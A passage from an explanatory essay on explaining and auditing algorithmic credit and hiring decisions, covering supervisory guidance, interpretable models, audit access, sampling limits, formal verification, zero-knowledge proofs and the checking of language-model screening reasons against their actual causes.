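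The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and a handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC had used that handbook to ask banks with hard-to-evaluate models to determine whether the level of explainability suited each model's use. The new guidance contains no comparable request. In a later framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) confirmed that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so they cover an ordinary credit model built from boosted trees.

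### Approving a model that is hard to explain

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is moving towards more explicit expectations. Its *Guideline E-23*, published in final form in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, a bank must consider how explainable a model needs to be when it first decides to build one. The level needed can depend on the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers will then evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.

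OSFI, however, sets no minimum level of explainability and does not require interpretable models. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using the model anyway. An auditor applying E-23 would therefore check whether the bank set a level of explainability in advance, whether the model met it, and what the bank did if it didn't.

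Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider what a supervisor should do when a complex model predicts better but cannot meet such a standard. They list five limits of explanation methods:

- An explanation may not represent how the model actually reached its decision.
- A small change in the inputs can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
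- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The lack of an accepted measure is a particular problem for supervisors, who could disagree with a bank about whether an explanation is good enough and have no agreed test to settle it. Supervisors also expect closer scrutiny of riskier models and treat complexity as a source of risk, so the rules tend to require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

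Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest first requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing the two in various scenarios. Supervisors could then waive part of the explainability standard for a model whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", provided the shortfall in explainability was limited. They would also consider how risky the use was. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and automatic mechanisms to halt the model in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit their use to certain kinds of exposure or set a floor on the results.

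These safeguards suit a supervisor who mainly worries that the bank might lose money. Ana would not learn from stability tests or emergency stops why the lender refused her, and the lender would still have to give her the principal reasons even if a bank supervisor granted it a waiver.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. The core of the argument is:

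1. Post-hoc explanations are not faithful to the models they explain.
2. On structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models often predict as well as complex ones.
3. So organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin supports the first premise with a short argument. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation that is needed alongside the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

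An explanation that always predicts the same output as the model can still misdescribe it, because the explanation may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the formula could give race a weight even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations.

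The proof applies to the kind of explanation Rudin defines, a second model meant to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour, but not to a partial description. "Without the missed payment, you would have been approved" is exactly true of the model that refused Ana, though it describes only a small part of that model's behaviour. An organisation that only needs to report what a decision depended on can therefore give a faithful account of a black box, provided that it tests the account on the model instead of inferring it from an approximation.

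Rudin has other reasons to prefer simple models. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure is about 3%. Judges also have to combine the score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about this omission. They could learn what even a black-box score leaves out from a published list of its inputs, but they still would not know how much to adjust the score.

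COMPAS also shows that readability and disclosure are different. Based on its documentation, Rudin believes COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. A law that only required organisations to use simple models would not help defendants if vendors could keep those models secret.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin's best-known evidence for the second premise is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Human experts designed COMPAS, however, so matching it does not by itself show that the rules can match a modern learning method. Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable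 and standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. (The rules also use sex, which in many settings would be unlawful. Readability makes that obvious but does not make it lawful.)

A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to Ana's case. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data. One of them, an additive model Rudin helped build, won a prize.

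Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually cannot identify a single best model, and many different models may predict almost equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. This explains why accurate interpretable models might be common, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset, and finding it can be a hard computational problem.

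The invented lender shows what a simpler form can cost. The best formula that only adds up separate effects is the one LIME fits when it weights all eight kinds of applicant equally:

score = 83.75 − 17.5D − 17.5M − 5S

The simpler formula gives every applicant a score that is wrong by 3.75 points, but at a threshold of 60 it makes the same eight decisions as the original. If the lender raised the threshold to 65, the formula would refuse applicants with high debt and a short history, whom it scores at 61.25, while the original would score them at 65 and approve them. The harm from using a simpler formula therefore depends on the decision it is used for as well as on its average error.

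Adding one term for the combination of debt and a missed payment would remove the error completely. A lender can use a black box to find such missing terms. If boosted trees predict better than its scorecard, the developers can look for the interaction responsible and add it to the scorecard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise similar advice from insurance supervisors, who suggest that insurers use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

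Research since Rudin's article gives the second premise mixed support. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But neural networks for tabular data have improved. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial datasets that can make predictions for a new table without further training. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it scored 0.939 on average, compared with 0.752 for the best boosted trees at their default settings.

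That gap looks larger than it is because the researchers rescaled the results so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. The original measure was AUC, which for a credit model is the chance that it ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. If the best and worst methods on a dataset had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78, a rescaled gap of 0.187 would be an AUC gap of less than 0.004. The comparison was also with boosted trees, which are black boxes themselves. The result suggests that a lender choosing a readable model may now give up more accuracy than in 2018, at least with small datasets, but the lender would have to measure the difference on its own data.

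### What a duty to use interpretable models would require

Rudin's proposals are narrower than the article's title suggests. The main proposal would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

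A ban on complex models where a readable one performs the same would need to define "the same". Suppose a lender tests two models on 10,000 past borrowers and they disagree about 500 of them. The 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 0.44 percentage points (1.96 × √500 / 10,000). A readable model that scored 0.3 points lower might be just as accurate, and a court could not tell from this test. Someone would have to decide how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, and whether overall accuracy is the right measure for a lender that loses more from a default than from a refusal.

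The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a lender's failure to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists. A duty to look for less discriminatory models has the same problem. Rudin's reporting duty does too, but it would at least show which methods the lender tried. It closely resembles the first step that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, although they are far more willing than Rudin to accept a black box afterwards. This shared proposal seems the best supported of the options because it does not assume which kind of model will predict better.

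### Whether people understand a readable model

Rudin's conclusion also assumes that people benefit from seeing how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either few features or many, and participants either could see its internal workings or could not. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

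People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest the extra detail overloaded them.

These participants were not auditors, and they made quick estimates, whereas an auditor can spend a week on a formula. The experiments are more relevant to a loan officer. Giving the officer the lender's formula could help her explain a score of 40 but make her less likely to notice that the score is absurd for a particular applicant. A regulator that requires interpretable models to improve human oversight should therefore test whether staff catch more errors with them.

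### Banning complex models or auditing them

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) asks when a regulator should ban complex models and when it should allow them but control them through simple summaries. In the paper's mathematical model, a lender wants its predictions to minimize squared error, while the regulator prefers somewhat different predictions. The regulator knows how the data are distributed but cannot take in the lender's whole model. It sees only a summary, which is a linear formula with a few features fitted to the model's scores. The regulator can dictate the coefficients of that summary, and the lender chooses everything else.

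Let *f* be the score the lender would choose and *r* the score the regulator would prefer. Both policies leave some error from the regulator's point of view. A ban forces the lender to use a simple formula, which cannot reproduce all of *r*. An audit leaves in place whatever part of the disagreement, *f* − *r*, the summary does not capture. Blattner and colleagues prove that the audit is better for the regulator exactly when

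error in summarising (*f* − *r*) < error in summarising *r*

A regulator should allow complex models if it can describe its disagreement with the lender more easily than it can describe the whole scoring model it would prefer.

Suppose the regulator accepts the invented lender's formula except for the 5 points it takes off for a short credit history, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The average squared distance from the regulator's preferred scores is then:

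| Policy | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Leave the lender alone | 12.5 |
| Allow only a formula based on debt | 90.6 |
| Allow only a formula that adds separate effects of debt and a missed payment | 14.1 |
| Allow the full model, but control its average score and how that varies with debt | 6.25 |
| Allow the full model, but control its average score and how that varies with credit history | 0 |

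Debt is the better single feature for summarising the lender's scores, because it lowers them by 17.5 points on average, compared with 5 for a short history. But the regulator does not object to how the lender treats debt. Blattner and colleagues call a summary of the model's average behaviour "agnostic" and one that focuses on where the regulator and lender disagree "targeted", and they prove that the targeted one is best for the regulator. A regulator worried about unequal scores between groups should examine the features that best predict group membership, even if they contribute little to the score.

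The test of these policies used about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used boosted trees and more than 500 features to predict default within two years. Without restrictions, it was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse. An agnostic summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one reduced it to almost zero, while the predictions remained good. Complex models with suitable controls also did better when the regulator's aim was accurate prediction in a recession.

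These results are a good argument against crude bans, but a weaker one against Rudin. The simple model in the experiment was a linear regression on a few variables, whereas Rudin has in mind additive models and rule lists optimised by algorithms. The result in the table also depends on which simple model is used for comparison. The lender's formula, including the interaction, is short enough for anyone to read, so a regulator that allowed all readable formulas could remove the 5-point penalty and get exactly the scores it wants.

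The regulator in the theoretical model also knows exactly what it wants and has an accurate summary of the lender's scores. A real regulator may discover its objection only after seeing something strange in a lender's model, and would not have known to target it. If a regulator suspects a gap between groups and can estimate each applicant's group, as the researchers did from names and locations, it could also measure the gap directly without summarising the lender's model.

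### Constraints that guarantee part of a model's behaviour

Some models that nobody can read are still guaranteed to obey a constraint, which places them between a black box and a fully readable model. Rudin treats such constraints as a mild form of interpretability. The most common is a monotonic constraint, which lets the output move in only one direction as a feature increases. For example, a lender can require that the score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same.

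Software for boosted trees can enforce this while it builds the model. It rejects a split at an income of €30,000, for example, if applicants earning more would get a lower value. It also limits later splits so that they cannot reverse the order. Each tree's value then never falls as income rises, and neither does the sum of 500 such trees. The guarantee covers every possible applicant, including those no auditor would think to test. It also extends to decisions, so if the lender approves someone, it would approve an otherwise identical person with a higher income.

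A similar guarantee that more debt can never raise the score would make explanations more dependable. An applicant who reduced her debt by more than the lender suggested could not lose points by doing so. If she owed more than the baseline applicant, the Shapley value for her debt could not be positive, because it averages score changes that are all zero or negative. Nobody would need an attribution to find out whether a little more debt could help, and attributions are often no better than guessing for that kind of question.

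The guarantee does not show how much the score rises with income, or whether it rises at all. It applies only when the other features stay fixed, so an applicant who takes a better-paid job could still see her score fall because her length of employment resets. It also does not prevent discrimination. A score that never falls as working hours rise would satisfy a monotonic constraint but could still disadvantage women, because more women than men work part-time.

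Another constraint limits how features can combine. If each tree in a boosted model tests only one condition, it uses only one feature. The developers can then add up all the trees that use income to get one curve, do the same for each other feature, and read the whole model as a set of curves. Allowing two conditions per tree lets pairs of features interact, as debt and missed payments do in the lender's formula, but rules out interactions among three or more.

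A constraint can also be wrong. Having very few credit accounts and having very many might both be signs of risk, and a model whose predicted risk can only rise or only fall with the number of accounts would misjudge one of the two groups. Even a sensible constraint may only hide a problem in the data. The pneumonia researchers could have required that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk. Because the records showed the opposite pattern, the model would probably have given asthma no effect. It would no longer have rated asthmatics as safer than other patients, but it would still have underestimated their risk without intensive care. The researchers would also have needed to identify asthma, chest pain and heart disease as problems separately, since a constraint on one feature does not constrain the others.

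## How access, sampling and proof limit an auditor's conclusions

An auditor's conclusions depend partly on what the lender allows the auditor to see. For example, a lender that builds a monotonic constraint on income into its boosted trees can truthfully claim that a higher income never lowers anyone's score. An auditor can confirm this by checking each tree, but not by submitting applications alone.

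### What each level of access supports

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the lender claims, and whether its claims are consistent | Whether the claims are true of the model |
| Logged decisions | Approval rates by group, and repayment by approved borrowers | How the model would treat kinds of applicant not in the log |
| Black-box access | Whether a particular change to an application changes the result | Whether a pattern holds for every possible applicant |
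| White-box access | How the model computes its scores and, for some models, what is true for every input | Where a pattern came from, and what the lender wanted |
| Training data and staff | The source of a pattern, and what the developers knew and intended | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |

Even a large log of decisions may lack a field the auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's rules for hiring audits require historical data where enough exists, but do not let auditors infer a candidate's missing race or sex. If most candidates left those fields blank, thousands of logged decisions might not be enough for an audit.

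An auditor who has only the training data can't tell which model was built from it, because the same records can produce many different models. Cen and Alur conclude that only access to the trained model provides evidence about the specific system in use, and that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Black-box access doesn't require a lender to reveal its code, and it lets a regulator apply the same test to many lenders' models.

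### The case for more than black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more than this minimum. They call for white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

Much of the evidence that auditors need internal access comes from language and image models. An auditor who can see such a model's internal values can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. That calculation does not work for boosted trees, whose scores move in steps, but several other arguments for internal access apply to a lender. Auditors who can only query a system choose their queries by guessing what might go wrong, so they tend to miss unusual failures. They also cannot test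 parts of the system separately. If the lender's software applies a fixed rule after the model produces a score, an auditor who sees only final decisions may blame the model for the rule's effects. And a developer who knows the test cases can correct the results for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Cen and Alur describe a case that shows the value of examining how developers built a system. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked Facebook much earlier to justify the weight.

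The two papers partly agree. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions, but they think auditors often do not need access to the whole development process, since a regulator cannot design a separate audit for every system. It seems best to match the auditor's access to the claim being tested. An auditor can find out whether part-time work lowers an applicant's score by submitting applications, but can learn why the lender penalises part-time work only from the lender's records and staff.

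### What access costs

A lender's training method may be its most valuable trade secret. The training records contain financial details of thousands of people, and EU data protection law limits an authority's access to what is necessary and proportionate. Leaked parameters could also help fraudsters work out what to put on an application.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) argues that companies will never adopt audits that expose their models or their customers' data, and that in fields such as medicine, handing over the data may be illegal. Casper and colleagues think that auditors and developers can manage these risks. An auditor could run analyses on the lender's computers through an interface that does not release the parameters, or work in a secure room on the lender's premises. Contracts and professional rules could forbid disclosure, as they do in financial auditing.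 Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of large-scale inspection, since it employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

The interface would need careful design, because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for resolving disputes about particular requests, much as courts and authorities already weigh trade secrets under the GDPR. These arrangements look workable for banks, which are used to admitting financial auditors and supervisors. They would help journalists less, because banks don't have to admit them.

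### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an auditor with black-box access runs a lender's model on 3,000 applications picked at random from those the lender receives. The auditor looks for failures, meaning refusals of people whom the lender's written policy promises to approve, and finds none.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a rate of 0.1%, that comes to just under 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* tests without a failure, the limit is

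1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A failure rate just below this limit would still produce about 1,000 wrongful refusals in a million decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests. Running that many is feasible if a program can recognise a failure, but not if a lawyer has to read every file.

The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If 60 of the 3,000 applicants were over 70, the tests show only that the failure rate for that age group is below about 5%.

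These calculations hold only if the tests resemble real cases and the model stays the same. An auditor who invents applications by choosing each feature at random measures the failure rate among invented applicants, which could be far from the rate among real ones. If the lender retrains the model, the limit no longer applies. If the lender fixes the failures an auditor found, a perfect result on the same 3,000 cases shows only that those cases now pass, so the auditor has to draw a new sample.

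The right conclusion from an audit can depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test whose starting hypothesis acts like a legal presumption. Suppose a regulator allows a lender's model a failure rate of 0.1%, and the auditor runs 300 tests without a failure. The upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 1%, which is too high to prove that the lender complied, but the lender would still win if the auditor had to prove a violation.

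### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can cover the inputs that sampling misses. The auditor states a property precisely, and a program either proves that the property holds for every possible input or finds an input that violates it.

For example, a program can check whether a short credit history ever changes a decision in a model made of 500 trees by searching for two applicants who differ only in credit history, one approved and the other refused. If the trees it has examined give a set of applicants at most 30 points, and the remaining trees can add at most 25, nobody in that set can reach the threshold of 60, so the program can skip the whole set, which may include millions of possible applicants. If it eliminates every set this way, it proves that no such pair exists. The search may take too long for a large model, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially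 with the model's size.

A proof covers the rare cases that random tests miss, and it holds regardless of who applies. But it establishes only the stated property. For the lender that penalises part-time work, an auditor can easily prove that changing the sex on a form never changes the decision, because the model does not receive that field. This does not settle whether the legal test is about the sex field or about the rule's greater effect on women. A proof about the model alone also cannot establish the gap in approval rates, because that gap also depends on who applies.

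### When the explainer has something to lose

Developers who use an explanation to debug their own model want it to be accurate, but a bank that has refused someone a loan may not. If the applicant could use an accurate explanation to show that the bank discriminated, the bank would prefer one that she cannot contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations fail when interests conflict in this way, because many explanations fit the same decision and the bank chooses among them.

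They identify four choices that affect the explanation: the method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data. (Ana's reasons changed with the reference data when the baseline switched from Ben to Carla.) They found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset. The explanations also depended on the model: for a typical applicant, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

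An auditor can't rely on an explanation just because it looks reasonable. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A party that controls the model can also make its explanations misleading.

An examiner must at least be able to query the model to check its explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and look for discrimination directly. This is good advice for an examiner, but Ana cannot query the model and the law may entitle her to reasons, so somebody still has to check whether the reasons she received are true.

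Bordt and colleagues also believe that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. They are right if nobody has specified what the reason should explain. But once a rule specifies the method and the comparison, a statement about which feature lowered Ana's score the most is either true or false.

A lender's interests may also affect which model it builds. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, analyse a firm that chooses how explainable to make its algorithm. Its expected fine is

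(1 − p) × m × η × F

where *p* is the probability that the algorithm complies with the law, *m* the probability of an audit, η the probability that an audit detects a violation and *F* the fine. Explainability makes it cheaper for the firm to comply, but may also raise η. With a 10% chance of a violation, a 50% chance of an audit and a fine of €1 million, raising η from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the expected fine from €20,000 to €40,000. Unless explainability saves the firm more than that €20,000, it does better with an opaque model.

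Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can give them even more reason to avoid explainability, if regulators respond by auditing the explainable ones more often. Lambin and Raizonville's analysis is theoretical, so it does not show how often firms behave this way. But it is a reason to set a minimum standard of explainability, one of the remedies they suggest, instead of relying on audits to encourage it.

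### Limiting the explainer's choice

A regulator can reduce the lender's discretion by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the baseline before the lender makes any decisions. The lender can then no longer pick a different baseline for each applicant, but it can still choose a model based on the explanations that model produces.

Auditors can also run their own tests. Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the answers come from the deployed model and the company treats the auditor's cases like any others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make cheating harder. The company must decide a large set of cases and send a digest of all its answers, so it cannot change them later. The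 auditor then uses an encrypted retrieval method to read only the answers for the real test cases, without the company learning which they are. To hide unfairness, the company would have to falsify many more answers than if it knew the test cases.

The more answers a company falsifies, the more likely the auditor is to catch it. The auditor might already know the true decisions in 50 of the cases, perhaps from ordinary customers. If the company cannot recognise these cases and falsifies 5% of its answers at random, the auditor will catch at least one false answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

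Testing the model cannot reveal some facts, such as how many explanation settings the lender tried before choosing one. A regulator could require records of these facts that a named officer swears are complete. The officer might still lie, but would risk a penalty, and the auditor could check the records against emails and the testimony of other staff.

### Tying a finding to the deployed model

Ana may learn nothing about her refusal from an audit of last month's model, because the model may have changed since. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm changed without notice.

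The simplest safeguard is a version record, which lists the model file, the threshold, the code that prepares the inputs and the dates when the lender used them. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, makes the record easier to check because in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If the auditor notes the hash of the model tested in March, and the lender stores the current model's hash with every decision, anyone can see whether Ana's refusal is recorded under the tested model.

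A cryptographic commitment lets a lender commit publicly to a model while keeping it secret. The lender combines the model with a random number, calculates the hash of the two and publishes it. Nobody can work out the model from the hash, and the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches it. If a court orders the lender to reveal the model, the court can check that it is the one the lender committed to.

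Kareem and Çeliktaş built a prototype that creates a signed record of each decision and links the records so that later changes are detectable. It produced about 4,120 records per second, which would be fast enough for most lenders. But the system relies on the issuer of the records being honest. An auditor can use the signature to check that nobody has altered Ana's record since the lender made it, but not that the committed model produced her score. To check that, the auditor could recalculate the score with the model or, without access to the model, would need another kind of evidence.

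### Proofs about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The lender could prove that it knows a model that matches its published commitment and gives Ana's application 40 points. Ana would learn that the committed model gave her this score, but she wouldn't learn the model's formula. If the statement were false, the lender would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passed the check.

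The same technique can prove more complicated statements. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses it to give each applicant a certificate of fairness. Suppose the sensitive feature is whether an applicant is a foreign worker. The software calculates how far her other data could move before the decision might change, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If the distances are 0.8 and 0.3, her certificate is the smaller, 0.3. Everyone whose other data are within 0.3 of hers gets the same decision, whether or not they are foreign workers. The method combines formal verification of fairness around one applicant with a proof that the lender carried out the verification correctly.

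A low certificate is not evidence of discrimination. Even if a model ignored foreign-worker status completely, an applicant close to the threshold would get a low certificate, because a small change in her other data would alter the decision. A high certificate rules out dependence on the sensitive feature for people similar to the applicant who receives it, but it does not rule out the use of a proxy such as part-time work.

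*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations. The lender commits to its model and to the settings of LIME, then proves that it calculated the applicant's explanation correctly. Because LIME is partly random, a lender could otherwise rerun it until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, and neither can control the result. These measures remove some of the choices that worried Bordt and colleagues, but a correctly calculated LIME explanation still has all of LIME's usual weaknesses.

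Other systems prove fairness for whole groups. OATH checks the gap in approval rates between groups of actual applicants, which a proof about the model alone cannot do. *FairZK* (2025) instead measures fairness from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about its inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes proofs that a developer trained a model as claimed.

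| System | Reported cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 1.17 minutes per certificate on a German credit dataset, for networks with about ten hidden units or fewer | Whether groups have similar approval rates |
| ExpProof | Up to 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, for small networks | Whether the explanation is a good one, and whether the developer trained the model honestly |
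| OATH | 0.23 seconds when a customer applies, and later 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters | Whether the law requires similar approval rates |
| FairZK | 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters | Whether the chosen measure of fairness is the legal one |
| *Trustless Audits* | $2,417 to prove the training of one image model | Whether the input data are genuine, without further proofs |

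*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for models that use tables of data, as credit models do. This is still several orders of magnitude slower than running the model. A lender could save money by proving only a random sample of its decisions. If a prediction takes 1 millisecond and a proof takes 800 milliseconds, proving 1% of decisions would take about 9 milliseconds per decision on average, including the prediction. But the sampling limit would then apply again, because valid proofs for 3,000 randomly chosen decisions would show only that fewer than about 0.1% of all decisions came from another model.

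### Verifying the procedure instead of disclosing the code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) made the legal case for this approach before most of these systems existed. It argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behavior from its code, and the code of a learning procedure does not contain the rule it learned. Publishing the rule could also help people game it, and someone who has read it may still wonder whether officials applied it to her.

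The last problem is especially clear in a lottery, such as the US State Department's lottery for diversity visas. An applicant who reads the lottery's code can see that it is meant to choose people at random, but she can't tell from the code whether the draw she lost was random.

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to show that they made every decision under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently. They call this procedural regularity. An organisation could commit to its rule in advance, then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it followed the rule in each case. It could also prove some properties of the rule itself, for example that a credit model does not use race. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short summary of the work, recommends that policymakers think in terms of "invariants", facts about a system that are true whatever its input. Organisations would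 have to plan for this from the start, because it is much harder to add to a finished system.

Procedural regularity would mean that the lender had not secretly used a different model for Ana. It would not make the model's rule a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a lender could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, even if that rule took 25 points from every part-time worker.

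Their proposal also works best when people already know which properties matter. The researchers who built the pneumonia model would not have asked for a proof about asthma before they saw the strange rule. Reading a model, if it is simple enough, can reveal a problem that nobody thought to specify. A regulator that accepts proofs in place of disclosure should therefore still give some auditors white-box access, under the safeguards that Casper and colleagues describe, so they can look for properties worth proving.

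## Decisions made by language models

The invented lender's model uses three features, so an auditor can list everything that might affect Ana's score. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes text of varying length and generates text in reply. Employers and lenders can use one to judge people without training their own model. It can also generate reasons for its judgements when prompted, which boosted trees cannot do, but an auditor has to check whether those reasons are accurate.

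### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for an accounting job. It uses a language model to summarise each application, score the candidate out of 100 and give the main reason for the score. A recruiter reads the summaries of the 20 highest-scoring candidates and never opens the other applications. Dina has nine years' experience and an 18-month gap in employment from when she had a baby. She misses the shortlist, and the main reason given for her score is "limited experience with the company's accounting software".

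Dina's file has no fixed list of features. An auditor could treat each of its 40 lines as a feature and calculate Shapley values, but 40 lines form more than a trillion groups. The lines also depend on each other for their meaning. Deleting a job from her CV, for example, creates another gap.

The score can also change even when the file stays the same. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so Dina might score 78 on one run and 73 on the next.

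The employer wrote a page of instructions for a general-purpose model that it rents from the developer that trained it, so the employer has no access to the parameters or the training data. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version. A record of the audited system therefore has to include the model version, the employer's instructions and the settings that control randomness in the model's output.

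| Evidence | What it could show about Dina's rejection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | What the employer might tell her | Whether the reason is true of the decision |
| Reasoning written before the score | Some of what affected the score | Influences that the reasoning omits |
| Repeated runs with the gap removed | Whether the gap lowers her chances | Whether it made the difference on the run that counted |
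| Shortlisting rates for men and women | Whether the system disadvantages women | Why, and whether the employer can justify it |
| Later performance of the people hired | Whether high scores predict good work | How the rejected candidates would have done |
| The model's internal activity | Whether the model registered that she is a mother | Whether this affected her score, unless someone alters it and reruns the model |

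### Testing a system whose answers vary

One rerun without the missed payment proved that Ana's refusal depended on it. For Dina, the auditor needs many runs. Suppose she makes the shortlist in 30 of 100 runs of her original file. The auditor then changes her job dates to close the gap, and she makes the shortlist in 55 of another 100 runs. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 38, so the gap lowers her chances.

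Running each version only once would have been nearly useless. At these rates, the two runs would give the same result 48% of the time, and the gap would appear to help her another 13.5% of the time.

Showing that Dina was rejected for this interview because of the gap is harder. The system rejects her in 70% of runs with the gap and 45% without it. If closing the gap never turns an acceptance into a rejection, the gap caused 25 of every 70 rejections, or 36%. If it sometimes does, the share could be higher. The auditor can therefore prove that the system disadvantages people with career gaps but still be unable to show that Dina's gap was more likely than not the cause of her rejection. An employer could make the system easier to examine by turning off the random choice, although small changes in wording might still alter the score.

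### Stated reasons and causes

A stated reason is text that a model writes to explain its output. A cause of the output is something whose absence would have changed the output or made it less likely. A stated reason may describe an actual cause, but the auditor has to check whether it does.

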